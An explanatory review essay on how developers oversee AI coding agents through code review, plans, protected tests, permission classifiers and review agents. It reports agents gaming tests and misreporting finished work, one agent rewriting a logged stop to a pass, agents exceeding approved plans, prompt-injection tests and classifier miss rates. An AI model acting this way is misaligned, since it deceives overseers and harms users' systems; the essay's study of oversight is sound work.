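A static scanner such as Semgrep examines code without running it, so it can check thousands of commits by the same rules. A warning means the code matches a risky pattern, not necessarily that an attacker could exploit it. One rule produced 33% of the warnings. It flags automation files that refer to an outside component by a label that can later point to different code. This is a risk, but the count gives it the same weight as a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on a server. The scanner also misses mistakes that match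 no known pattern, so it would be unlikely to flag the rewrite run for keeping abandoned pages logged in.

The comparison has other problems. Developers chose when to let the agent write everything, so the commits may differ in kind as well as in who wrote them. Baumann and colleagues also report an overall rate of 0.13, barely above the human-only rate. For the average to be that low, the agent-written commits must contain at most about 6% of all the lines counted, although they come from 41% of sessions. The other commits must be much larger, perhaps because some add copied libraries or generated files that nobody typed. If so, those lines may lower the human rate and exaggerate the gap.

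The result is a good reason to check agent-written code more closely, but a weaker reason to have people do it, because a program found all of these warnings and a team could run it on every change. The low rate for shared authorship fits the idea that human involvement helps, but the people involved were writing code as well as reading it.

### Limits in open-source projects

Several open-source projects have turned this view into rules, and some refuse AI-written code altogether. The *Code of Conduct* for developing the Zig programming language bans all code and prose from language models, including spelling corrections. Godot's *Contribution policy 2026* (2026) announced that people would have to write all code for the game engine themselves, with AI limited to minor help such as code completion. The developers argued that AI can't take responsibility, and that they couldn't trust heavy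 users of AI to understand their code well enough to fix it. As of July 2026, Godot's *Pull request rules and guidelines* were milder, discouraging AI use and prohibiting only contributions made entirely by AI.

Other projects allow some AI-written code if the contributor understands it. The *AI contribution policy* of Graphite, a graphics editor, permits snippets of under 40 lines from a chat assistant. The contributor has to copy them in by hand, review every line and explain in writing why each one is correct. The policy forbids agent-written pull requests.

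The first draft of LLVM's policy limited newcomers to 150 lines, not counting tests, according to It's FOSS, a news site about open-source software. The current policy has no line limit but advises newcomers to start with contributions small enough to understand fully. The *AI policy* of Home Assistant, a home automation system, requires contributors to be able to explain every change.

Requiring contributors to understand their changes serves the purpose better than counting lines. Forty lines can contain a serious security hole, while a 500-line change that only renames something may be easy to follow. But understanding is harder to check than a line count. Maintainers (the people who run a project) have to question the contributor, which takes time, and the contributor can pass the questions on to a model.

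All these rules exist in large part to protect maintainers' time. *Sustaining open source in the age of generative AI* (2026), from CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source infrastructure software, describes how the Kyverno project came to adopt an AI policy. The discussion began with a message about 20 pull requests that had arrived within 15 minutes. Since June 2026, projects have also been able to limit how many pull requests each outside contributor can have open at once, according to GitHub's *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026).

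LLVM expects every contribution to be worth more to the project than the time maintainers spend reviewing it. Godot's maintainers say they find review rewarding partly because it teaches people who may later become maintainers, but a contributor who merely passes the feedback to a model doesn't learn from it.

These arguments are strongest for volunteers who receive code from strangers. A company knows its developers and pays its reviewers, so it may not need the same limits. The policies also show what experienced maintainers believe, not whether the limits reduce defects. Barriers have drawbacks too. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) says that contributing to open source once took considerable effort, which filtered for seriously engaged people but kept others out.

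### Reviewers miss defects too

Critics argue that reading code offers less assurance than it appears to, because human reviewers missed defects long before coding agents existed. An approval can even do harm if it makes people trust code that nobody has properly checked. Baumann and colleagues cite a study by Perry and colleagues in which developers with an AI assistant were more likely to write insecure code but felt more confident that it was secure.

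The usual reply is that reading code is useful if it catches some of the defects that other checks miss, even if it doesn't catch them all. Suppose a set of changes contains 100 defects and tests catch 80 of them. A reader who finds half of the remaining 20 cuts the number that ship to 10, but one who finds only two leaves 18 and might have done better to spend the time writing more tests. The benefit depends on how well people find the defects that tests miss, which may be harder to spot than the rest. Even a reader who finds no defects learns how the code works if they read it closely.

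People often approve an agent's changes without reviewing each one. About half the time, the agent users in Balepur and colleagues' study clicked a button that accepted all the proposed edits at once. They were students with little at stake, but a busy professional with a long queue of changes could easily do the same. Requiring approval doesn't prevent this, so supporters of human reading also want fewer or smaller changes.

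Slowing agents down sacrifices some of their benefits. In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) asked 20 regular users of GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code, to solve similar problems with Copilot and with an agent. With the agent, correctness rose by 35% on average and participants spent about half as much of their own time. But they also had trouble understanding what the agent had done, so they may have saved some of that time by not working to understand the code. A team that insists on full understanding would have to give up at least that part of the time saved.

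Having a person read the code is easier to justify for a change to a login system than for routine maintenance. LLVM insists on human readers but exempts one bot, which uses language models to maintain files that describe how to build the software. It also points to a pull request that came with a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether a compiler optimisation preserves a program's meaning, and calls the proof a strong signal of correctness.

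## The case for checking plans, limits and tests

Supporters of checking plans, limits and tests think people should decide what they want, what the agent must not do and what counts as success, and then accept most agent-written code without reading it. Similarly, a reviewer who has a proof from Alive2 can accept an optimisation without following every line of it, though the evidence for agent-written code would usually be weaker than a proof.

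Programmers have made a similar change before. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* recounts how they came to rely on proofs and test suites when it became impractical to check every machine instruction a compiler produced. The comparison is limited because a compiler translates a program with an exact meaning, while an agent has to guess what a request leaves out.

*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) proposes that reviewers audit the specification, a written description of what the software must do, and treat the code as disposable because an agent can regenerate it. One developer similarly told Dhanorkar and colleagues that the code can become "a complete black box" if the specification captures everything the team wants and people take full responsibility for the tests. Thoughtworks still wants people to inspect the relevant parts of the diff.

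### The working parts

The specification comes first. It usually describes the purpose of a change, the intended behaviour and the acceptance criteria, which are the conditions the finished work must meet. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found specification files in more than 73,000 public GitHub projects, almost all of them added since the start of 2025.

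The agent then drafts a plan, which a person corrects and approves before the team splits it into small tasks. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) describe a process in which the user approves each document before the next stage begins. A new agent carries out each task and receives only the task's text, some fixed rules and a list of the files it may change.

Limits can be instructions or software. In an example from Thoughtworks of an instruction failing, an agent starts with a rule about where to store login tokens, reads a long security guide and a test log, and later stores a token in a place the rule forbids. The rule is still in its context, but buried. *Steerability via constraints* (Winninger, 2026) assumes any instruction can fail this way and argues for limits outside the model. The agent runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the user's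 own, and a filter lets it reach only approved websites. Linters (programs that look for forbidden patterns in code) and type checkers (which verify that functions exchange the kinds of data they declare) reject code that breaks the rules.

The team can also stop the agent from editing the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) found that hiding tests, making them read-only or letting the agent stop and ask a person to step in reduced cheating on tests, though the effect varied between the 2025 models it tested.

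At the end, a person reads a short summary. The format Thoughtworks recommends links each requirement to a test and its result, and includes what could go wrong. The tests run before anyone looks at the change.

### The login timeout again

Each of these checks could have exposed the problem in the rewrite run.

| Check | What the developer sets | Effect on the rewrite run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specification | Log out anyone who has been away for an hour, even if they left a page open | The finished change breaks this requirement |
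| Approved plan | Raise the limit in the settings file | Rewriting the session module departs from the plan |
| File limits | The agent can write only to the settings file | The harness refuses the rewrite |
| Protected tests | The agent can run the tests but not edit them | One test keeps failing until the agent changes its code or reports the conflict |

The first three need some foresight, because somebody has to think of the user who walks away or already know that the fix belongs in the settings file. The agent can help find the right place for the fix by exploring the code before it proposes a plan. This developer needs less foresight with the protected test, because whoever wrote it had already thought of the user who walks away.

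Protecting tests has a drawback, because some of them are out of date. If the team wants open pages to stay logged in, the agent can't finish the job and has to hand the test back to a person. A person should make that decision because it affects security, but handing tests back is a nuisance when someone has only renamed a button that appears in a hundred of them.

### How experienced developers oversee agents

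Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. All 17 used agents for professional work at least weekly, and 13 had seven or more years of programming experience. Their oversight took four forms:

- Control in advance: they set limits and wrote standing instructions. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete, while others accepted the default settings. Several felt they had little control over what the agent then did.
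- Planning with the agent: they split the work into small tasks and sometimes wrote the most important piece of code themselves. They found it hard to know how much detail the agent needed.
- Live monitoring: they rarely did this. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run, and one preferred restarting with a new prompt to correcting the agent midway.
- Review afterwards: this came up most often. One developer approved every line in a large existing system, whereas another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

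The researchers asked what people did before, during and after a run, so the division partly reflects their questions.

Relying on tests is appealing largely because rerunning them takes far less effort than reviewing the code again after every fix. One developer turned to written specifications because criticising every step was "not scalable if I have to move fast".

When reviewing finished work, the developers used four shortcuts. They assumed that the agent had followed the plan and that the code was correct if it passed the tests. They also skimmed the output for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier.

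Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to limited time. They didn't measure how many defects got through, and their participants mostly gave agents small tasks, where shortcuts are less likely to miss a serious problem. The interviews are also more than a year old. But trusting the plan and the tests is close to what supporters of this view recommend, so it matters whether plans and tests are reliable.

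### Whether agents follow plans

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs by four models on real GitHub issues. The standard plan had four steps: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the code, and test the fix. They scored each run on three fractions:

- the share of the plan's steps that occurred
- the share that first occurred in the right order
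- the number of steps in the plan, divided by the number of different kinds of step in the plan and the run together

The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three. A run that finds the code, fixes it and stops gets 0.5, 0.5 and 1, for an overall score of 0.63.

Devstral-small consistently followed the steps in order but added others. The remaining three models often skipped the test that reproduces the bug. The plan still helped. All four models solved fewer issues without it, and repeating it every five steps improved their results. A plan that left out a useful step generally did more harm than having no plan.

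Departing from a plan can be sensible. GPT-5 mini skipped the test meant to reproduce the issue mainly on easier problems. In some other cases, a model following the plan wrote a faulty test and got stuck trying to pass it, while the same model solved the issue without a plan. An agent that adapts may therefore do better work, but the developer then can't use the plan as a record of what the agent did.

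The models were small or fairly old, and the plan was a general bug-fixing procedure that no user had approved for the particular task. The score also covers only the kinds of steps and their order, so a run can score 1 and still make an unwanted change.

Abdo and Brom studied plans that people had approved, in nine features from seven of their own projects. The work included programs, books and the paper itself. After each group of tasks, the main agent compared the project's files with an earlier inventory. The rules required it to stop if it found a change that no task had declared. It reported undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks but stopped the work in only four of those 11.

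Most of these changes were harmless. Six came from a program that synchronised files with the cloud, and three were changes by the main agent that the users had requested or authorised partway through. The agents carrying out the tasks mostly kept to their listed files, but the main agent was less reliable. In one case, it logged a stop, then seconds later ran a script to change that entry to a pass. The script altered the wrong row, so the stop remained in the log, but the work continued. In another case, it took an ambiguous reply as permission to replace the figures in a book chapter, and added four tasks to a plan the users had already approved.

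Almost every control in this workflow was an instruction to the model it was supposed to restrain. An ordinary program could compare the files and halt the work without relying on the model's judgement. Abdo and Brom cite a study by Dhruv and colleagues in which a loop ran for 67 rounds despite a limit of 30, which was stated only in its instructions.

The count of 11 is too low, because Abdo and Brom found further undeclared changes that the agent had recorded as clean. They also had no comparison group, so the file lists may not be why the task agents stayed within bounds.

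### Coding rules and easier review

Rules enforced by tools might also make code easier to check. Winninger wrote two versions of a 500-line program, both with the same behavior. One followed ordinary coding rules, while the other followed stricter rules enforced by tools and kept the program's requirements next to the code they applied to. Gemma 4 e4b, a small open model, then looked for 11 planted security flaws, with or without a documentation tool that displayed what each function should do.

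| Code | Flaws found without the tool | Flaws found with the tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 6 of 11 (54.5%) | 9 of 11 (81.8%) |
| Constrained | 9 of 11 (81.8%) | 10 of 11 (90.9%) |

The reviewer raised no false alarms on the ordinary code. On the constrained code, 88.9% of its reports were correct without the tool and 95.7% with it.

The full improvement amounts to four more flaws found in one small artificial program, and Winninger calls the result preliminary. With an earlier prompt that had the model review the code in a single pass, the model found fewer flaws in the constrained code with the tool (4 of 8) than in the ordinary code without it (5 of 8). The two versions also differed in where their requirements were written, so the stricter rules may explain only part of the improvement. The experiment didn't test whether human reviewers would benefit.

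### Software its operator could not review

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* describes a healthcare practice's platform for functions such as scheduling and payroll. An operator without formal software training built it using coding agents. She couldn't realistically review the code, and agents did much of the technical checking. She kept control by approving the approach to each feature, trying the result in a private copy of the system, and deciding what went live. She also chose which lessons the agents carried into later sessions. File permissions and the system's design prevented the agents from accessing live data.

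This worked well for things she could see. She could try a scheduling page and judge whether it behaved as she wanted, but she couldn't tell by looking whether a backup was usable. Several monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that the backup was usable. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. One report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result, so missing checks weren't counted. In the most serious incident, a monitor treated long-running work as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the platform.

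The operator responded by having known failures recreated to confirm that the corresponding checks would catch them. The study also compared the project's checks with four public security references that nobody had consulted when creating the checks, and found that they covered 69 of the references' 84 items (82%). This is encouraging, but a check can address the right subject and still fail to work, as the backup monitors did.

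The evidence consists of two interviews with the operator, in June and August 2026, and six months of project records. It can establish how she worked and how particular checks failed, especially where the records confirm her account, but not that her methods reduced defects or made the platform secure. Problems that nobody noticed wouldn't appear in the interviews or the records. She also created both the platform and the way of overseeing it, so she may have judged them too favourably.

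### What passing tests show

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) had GitHub's Copilot agent rebuild an interactive data table as a library, a package of code that other programs can reuse. The agent used Claude Opus 4.7 in half of the 18 runs and GPT-5.5 in the rest. A working version of the table served as the specification, so the required behaviour was clear. A library does nothing visible by itself, so 222 tests checked a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library.

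In six runs, the agent had no access to the tests and delivered real but unfinished libraries that passed 148 to 189 tests. In the other 12 runs, it could run the tests but not read their code. One of these runs never used the tests and passed 161. The other 11 passed 221 or 222, but in seven of them, at least one of the table's four main features worked only through code in the demonstration page, because the library's own version of that feature was missing or unused. Where it was unused, the researchers could disable it without changing the score.

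One agent reported that it had finished a table with sorting and selection, but it had put everything in a single file of 1,758 lines and built no library. The instructions had explicitly asked for reusable parts, so the specification wasn't at fault. The test results were accurate about what the page did, but the tests didn't check whether it used a library.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compared coding agents' pass rates on two sets of tests across 30 programming tasks. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not the tests that combined those features. They passed nearly all the visible tests but often failed many of the hidden ones. The gap between the two pass rates tended to be larger for bigger programs. Its 90th percentile grew by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in code size, although size alone was a poor predictor of the gap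 (R² = 0.21).

Zhao and colleagues call this gap "reward hacking", meaning that the agent pursues the score at the expense of the real goal. But an agent that tries to combine the features and gets it wrong would produce the same gap. The result is equally misleading for a developer who relies on the visible tests.

A team can use the same method by holding back some tests until the agent has finished. If the agent receives the results and retries many times, it can start to write code to fit those tests too, so the team needs new ones. Hidden tests also have to cover the right things. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes an agent that updated a scheduling module for a newer version of Python but changed only the lines that the task exercised. A human developer had fixed the whole module. Both versions passed the tests for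 that task and the next, but with the agent's version, 8 of 10 tests failed in a later task.

Some software allows stronger checks. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) combines randomly generated tests with certificates, which are evidence about correctness that another program can verify. Agents repaired every defect this process detected. Compilers suit this approach because people can define a correct translation precisely. Certificates can't settle design choices such as how long an inactive user should stay logged in.

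### Who writes the specification and the tests

Checking tests instead of code assumes that the tests represent what people want, but agents often write the tests themselves. Nearly all the practitioners Agarwal and colleagues interviewed relied mainly on agent-written tests to verify code, and only some also read the code. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examined 5,439 agent changes that included test edits. In 52% of them, the agent made its last necessary code edit before writing any of the tests it kept, so the tests could easily repeat the code's mistakes.

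The tests may also check too little. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), agents' tests often still passed after researchers deliberately broke the code. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 36% of agents' test commits added mocks (simple stand-ins for real components), compared with 26% of other test commits. Mocks make tests faster and more predictable, but they can hide faults in the components they replace.

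Agents draft most specifications as well. Most of the tool users in Agarwal and colleagues' interviews read specifications only partially or had other agents review them. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) examined student projects in which one request to the agent was "you can write the spec". If the agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, and nobody reads the specification properly, people have checked almost none of the work.

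Specifications also go out of date. *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) treats the specification as the authority, so when the code doesn't match it, the team must fix one or the other. Thoughtworks generally trusts the code in existing projects, because an agent that follows an old document may bring back a design the team has abandoned. Trusting the code avoids that mistake, but then a mismatch doesn't show that the code is wrong, so a person has to decide whether the code or the specification reflects what the team wants.

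Most of the practitioners said that specifications made agents more reliable, though they couldn't separate this effect from improvements in the models. Some found that reading an agent's draft helped them work out what they wanted. One read each draft asking "is that what I want?" In the login-timeout case, the draft might have included "An open page keeps the user logged in," and a developer who read that could have objected before the agent wrote any code.

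## The case for automated approval and review

An approved plan and a good set of tests don't cover the commands an agent runs along the way, such as one that deletes a shared database. Supporters of automated approval argue that only another program can examine every action at the speed agents work. They want a model to allow or block each action, and people to handle the few cases it can't settle. They make the same argument about finished code. In the OpenAI post *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) argue that agents quickly produce more code than people can oversee thoroughly.

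### Approval fatigue

Permission prompts give a person control over risky actions, but asking more often can be less safe, because people who answer hundreds of prompts stop reading them closely. Researchers call this approval fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical guards for the same agent, one that asks the user about five actions and one that asks about hundreds. By the three-hundredth routine request, the second user is approving out of habit and may let a malicious action through, while the first still reads each request.

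The problem predates coding agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research from 2010 and 2012 that found few people read or understood the permission screens for new software, and that people tended to accept consent dialogs that looked familiar. It adds that an agent's action may not contain the information needed to judge it. The small edit to a test in the rewrite run is an example.

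*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, including some of those 80, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For instance, a routine-looking prompt to run a script called setup.py doesn't show what the script contains.

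### How auto mode works

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 as an optional preview. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on most individual and team plans would start in it. By 12 November, it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

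Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* gives the order in which Claude Code decides what to do with a tool call. With a few exceptions, the first step that applies settles the matter:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. Auto mode suspends any "allow" rule broad enough to let the agent run whatever code it likes.
2. It allows actions that only read files, and edits to files in the project folder. Some sensitive files, such as Claude Code's own settings, don't qualify.
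3. It sends everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands and web requests.
4. If the classifier blocks the call, the agent receives a refusal, as it would from a user.

Edits to project files skip the classifier because developers can review and undo them later. Both login-timeout runs could therefore make their edits without its approval. Auto mode mainly guards against actions that are destructive, hard to reverse or aimed outside the project. By default the classifier blocks downloading and running unknown code, sending sensitive data to outside servers, and deploying to production. It lets the agent install packages the project already lists and save work to the project's own repository.

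The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file, and the agent's tool calls other than simple lookups. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the results of its tool calls. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this is because an agent might argue persuasively for a bad action, and a web page or file might contain hostile instructions. A separate program scans tool results for such instructions and warns the agent about them.

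Because the classifier doesn't see tool results, if the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. Gomes and McPeak write in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's classifier, by contrast, can open project files before deciding, because the safety of running a script depends on what the script contains.

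Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast yes-or-no filter that leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model reasons about it before making a final decision. In tests published in March, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees, and both stages together blocked 0.4%.

The second stage also let more dangerous actions through. On 52 real cases of agents overstepping, the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the history of a shared branch.

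In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to permission prompts after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the prompted action. Users can also state a limit in conversation, such as "don't push", and the classifier blocks matching actions. That limit is lost if the harness drops the message while summarising a long session, so Anthropic recommends a rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

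OpenAI has a similar system for Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate it with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval. An automated reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative to four of the denied actions and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

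### What approval rates show

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of permission prompts. In August it reported 97% and suggested that many users click through by reflex. A high approval rate doesn't show this, though it may well be true. If 1% of prompts are dangerous, a user who reads every prompt and makes no mistakes will approve 99%. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which doesn't get tired, also approves about 99% of requests.

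The rise from 93% to 97% is just as ambiguous. Users may have become less careful, agents may have proposed fewer bad actions, or careful users may have switched to other modes.

Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. This too is weak evidence of inattention. People would probably reject more plans even if they read both equally carefully, because a plan contains more to disagree with than a routine command.

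As of June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had created a rule to allow certain shell commands, and most of those users had rules that let the agent run practically any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Many people clearly want to avoid prompts, although these settings don't show how carefully they read the ones they get. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

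### Comparing people with the classifier

Measuring attention directly requires prompts that people ought to refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for its August announcement. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

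The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands the testers had approved and did not block six they had refused. The other figures in the table can be calculated from these.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
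| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused only six (about 5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If similar people had also checked every command the classifier allowed, the catch rate would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt came at a random point, so testers who saw it late may have differed in other ways, such as clicking faster all along. Even early on, testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands. Fewer prompts alone wouldn't have made them reliable, which weakens the idea that people can handle the exceptions. People might pay more attention to an unusual request from an agent that has just hit several blocks than to one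 prompt in a long series, but the study didn't test this.

The study may make people look worse than they are. The testers had no code of their own at risk and could reasonably assume the test environment contained nothing valuable. Developers working on their own company's database might be more careful, although they may also be in a hurry. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the study didn't test the ambiguous cases of consent that caused most of the misses Anthropic examined in March.

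The announcement gives no false-alarm rate for the study. That rate matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands but been useless. The 0.4% rate comes from the March tests of an earlier version, so it may not apply to the version that caught 89%.

Anthropic also has an interest in the result. It sells Claude Code, and the study appeared in a post promoting a change that lets agents run longer without interruption. An independent comparison would be more convincing, though Anthropic's interest doesn't make the numbers wrong.

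In the manual-approval group of *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people approved 96 of 238 prompts in which an agent went beyond its task (40.3%) and refused about 60%. Each participant saw seven such prompts, so they may have become suspicious after the first few. The gap between 60% and 13.6% suggests that people's vigilance depends heavily on the situation.

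Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, a model graded the harm, and users had chosen their own mode. People may choose manual approval because they work on systems where mistakes do more damage.

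Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, tested how well the systems resist attacks by trying to hijack agents through hostile text in web pages and files. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models running in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models without it, so the test provides little evidence of how much protection auto mode adds. OpenAI's system made a bigger difference in the same test. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time when it had full access and 5.8% with automated review, though part of that drop may come from the sandbox.

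In March, Anthropic said that auto mode was a clear improvement for people who skip all checks, but arguably worse for anyone who carefully approves every action. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### How supervision changes with experience

People can also supervise an agent by watching it and stepping in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code use in late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode existed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this rose to over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of runs, compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions.

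Anthropic suggests that experienced users have moved from approving each step to actively monitoring the agent. This is plausible, but interruptions would probably rise even if people paid no more attention than before, because users who approve everything automatically can't refuse a bad action at a prompt and have to interrupt the agent to stop it. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more comfortable with agents from the start.

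Most interruptions probably had little to do with danger. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or supply missing technical context (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). These users were paying some attention, but wouldn't necessarily have spotted a harmful command in the second before it ran.

The study also found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. Baumann and colleagues found the opposite in the SWE-chat data. The two studies covered different users and used models to classify the conversations, which may explain the disagreement. Auto mode encourages the agent to keep working instead of asking questions, so users who rely on those questions may get fewer.

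### Review agents for finished code

A review agent examines a finished change and usually starts when someone opens a pull request. It reads the description and the diff, opens other files to see how the change fits in, and in some systems runs its own tests. It then comments on particular lines or gives an overall verdict.

AI can review agent-written code within minutes. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.8 million agent-written pull requests and found AI reviews on 248,641 of them (8.8%). The median wait for a first AI review was 1.2 minutes when the reviewer and the coding agent were different products, and 4.7 minutes when they were the same product.

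*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik et al., 2026) compared the outcomes of agent-written pull requests that received comments but no formal decision from a reviewer.

| Who commented | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review agents only | 281 | 45.2% | 34.9% | 19.9% |
| People only | 1,176 | 68.4% | 21.6% | 10.0% |

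They conclude that review agents should support human reviewers instead of replacing them. The merge rates don't establish this, though it may be good advice. A review agent typically comments whether or not anyone cares about a change, while people tend to comment on changes they might use. Pull requests with only automated comments may have gone unmerged because no maintainer was interested. A low merge rate also isn't always bad, since a good reviewer should stop bad code from merging.

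Chowdhury and colleagues also looked for keywords about serious problems, such as crashes and security flaws, in the comments on the 98 pull requests that closed without merging. In 60% of these pull requests, fewer than about a third of the comments mentioned such a problem. They argue that unhelpful comments contributed to the failures. But they didn't apply the same measure to pull requests that merged, which may have had just as many unhelpful comments.

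They cite another analysis that measures usefulness more directly. Developers acted on 60% of comments from people but only 0.9% to 19.2% of comments from review agents, depending on the agent.

### How many wrong patches get through

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 agent-written patches for Django whose quality was already known. The models worked at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before answering. All the patches had passed the benchmark's usual tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. Each model could read the code, run commands and write its own tests.

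The largest model, Opus, accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort. Both smaller models accepted about half at high effort. A reviewer might do much better on planted flaws, most of which Winninger's small reviewing model found. Opus rejected only two of the 35 correct patches at every effort level.

If one in six incoming patches is wrong, 83% are right without any review. Review by Opus at high effort raises this to 91% among the patches it accepts. The improvement is cheap, at about 12 cents per review, but roughly one in eleven accepted patches is still wrong.

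Opus may have done better than these figures suggest, because some acceptances counted as mistakes may have been reasonable. A model judged that the original bug report clearly required the tested behaviour for only six of the 55 wrong patches, and didn't require it for 32. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose product uses a review agent to approve code, but their conclusion that no setting makes a strong gate does little to promote it.

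Other reviewers have the opposite problem. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that five models, including GPT-4o, often rejected correct code after inventing plausible failures. Those models are older than Shen and colleagues' reviewers, which may also have benefited from being able to run tests to check whether a suspected failure really happens.

### Errors that the author and reviewer share

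A second reviewer helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. If two reviewers each miss 20% of defects independently, only 4% get past both, but if they miss the same defects, the second reviewer adds nothing.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that two models from the same family are closer to the second case, because they share much of their design and training data. A reviewer from the same family as the model that wrote the code may therefore miss defects for the same reason that model introduced them. The argument is strongest when the reviewer has no description of what the code should do. In the rewrite run, such a reviewer would find a session module that keeps open pages logged in and a test that checks for this behavior. Because the code and test match, the reviewer may see nothing wrong.

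Shared mistakes could be common in practice, because the same product wrote and reviewed 208,145 of the 248,641 pull requests in Selvanayagam and Ghaleb's data. However, one product can use several models, and different products can use the same one. The count also doesn't measure how often a reviewer actually missed something. The data show no obvious sign that products were lenient with their own code. Three of the four products that both write and review code left 58% to 65% more comments on average when reviewing their own work, though a small number of heavily commented pull requests accounted for most of the differences.

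*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites more direct evidence that models used as judges prefer their own output. This preference is often correct, because models that are better at writing also tend to be better at judging. But it does harm on problems the model itself gets wrong, where a reviewer is most needed.

A team can give the reviewer a written specification, use a model from another developer, or combine several reviews of the same change. Combining reviews improved overall accuracy in one study that *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* cites, but repeating a review doesn't catch errors that the model always misses.

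### Inconsistent verdicts

Automated reviewers are non-deterministic too. While testing Cursor's classifier, Gomes and McPeak looked for cases where repeated checks disagreed, such as six approvals and four blocks for the same action. They took such disagreement to mean that the classifier's instructions were too vague, and rewrote them until the answers became more consistent.

Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of Opus's high-effort reviews and got the same verdict every time. With only 20 repeats, as many as 16% of verdicts could still be unstable.

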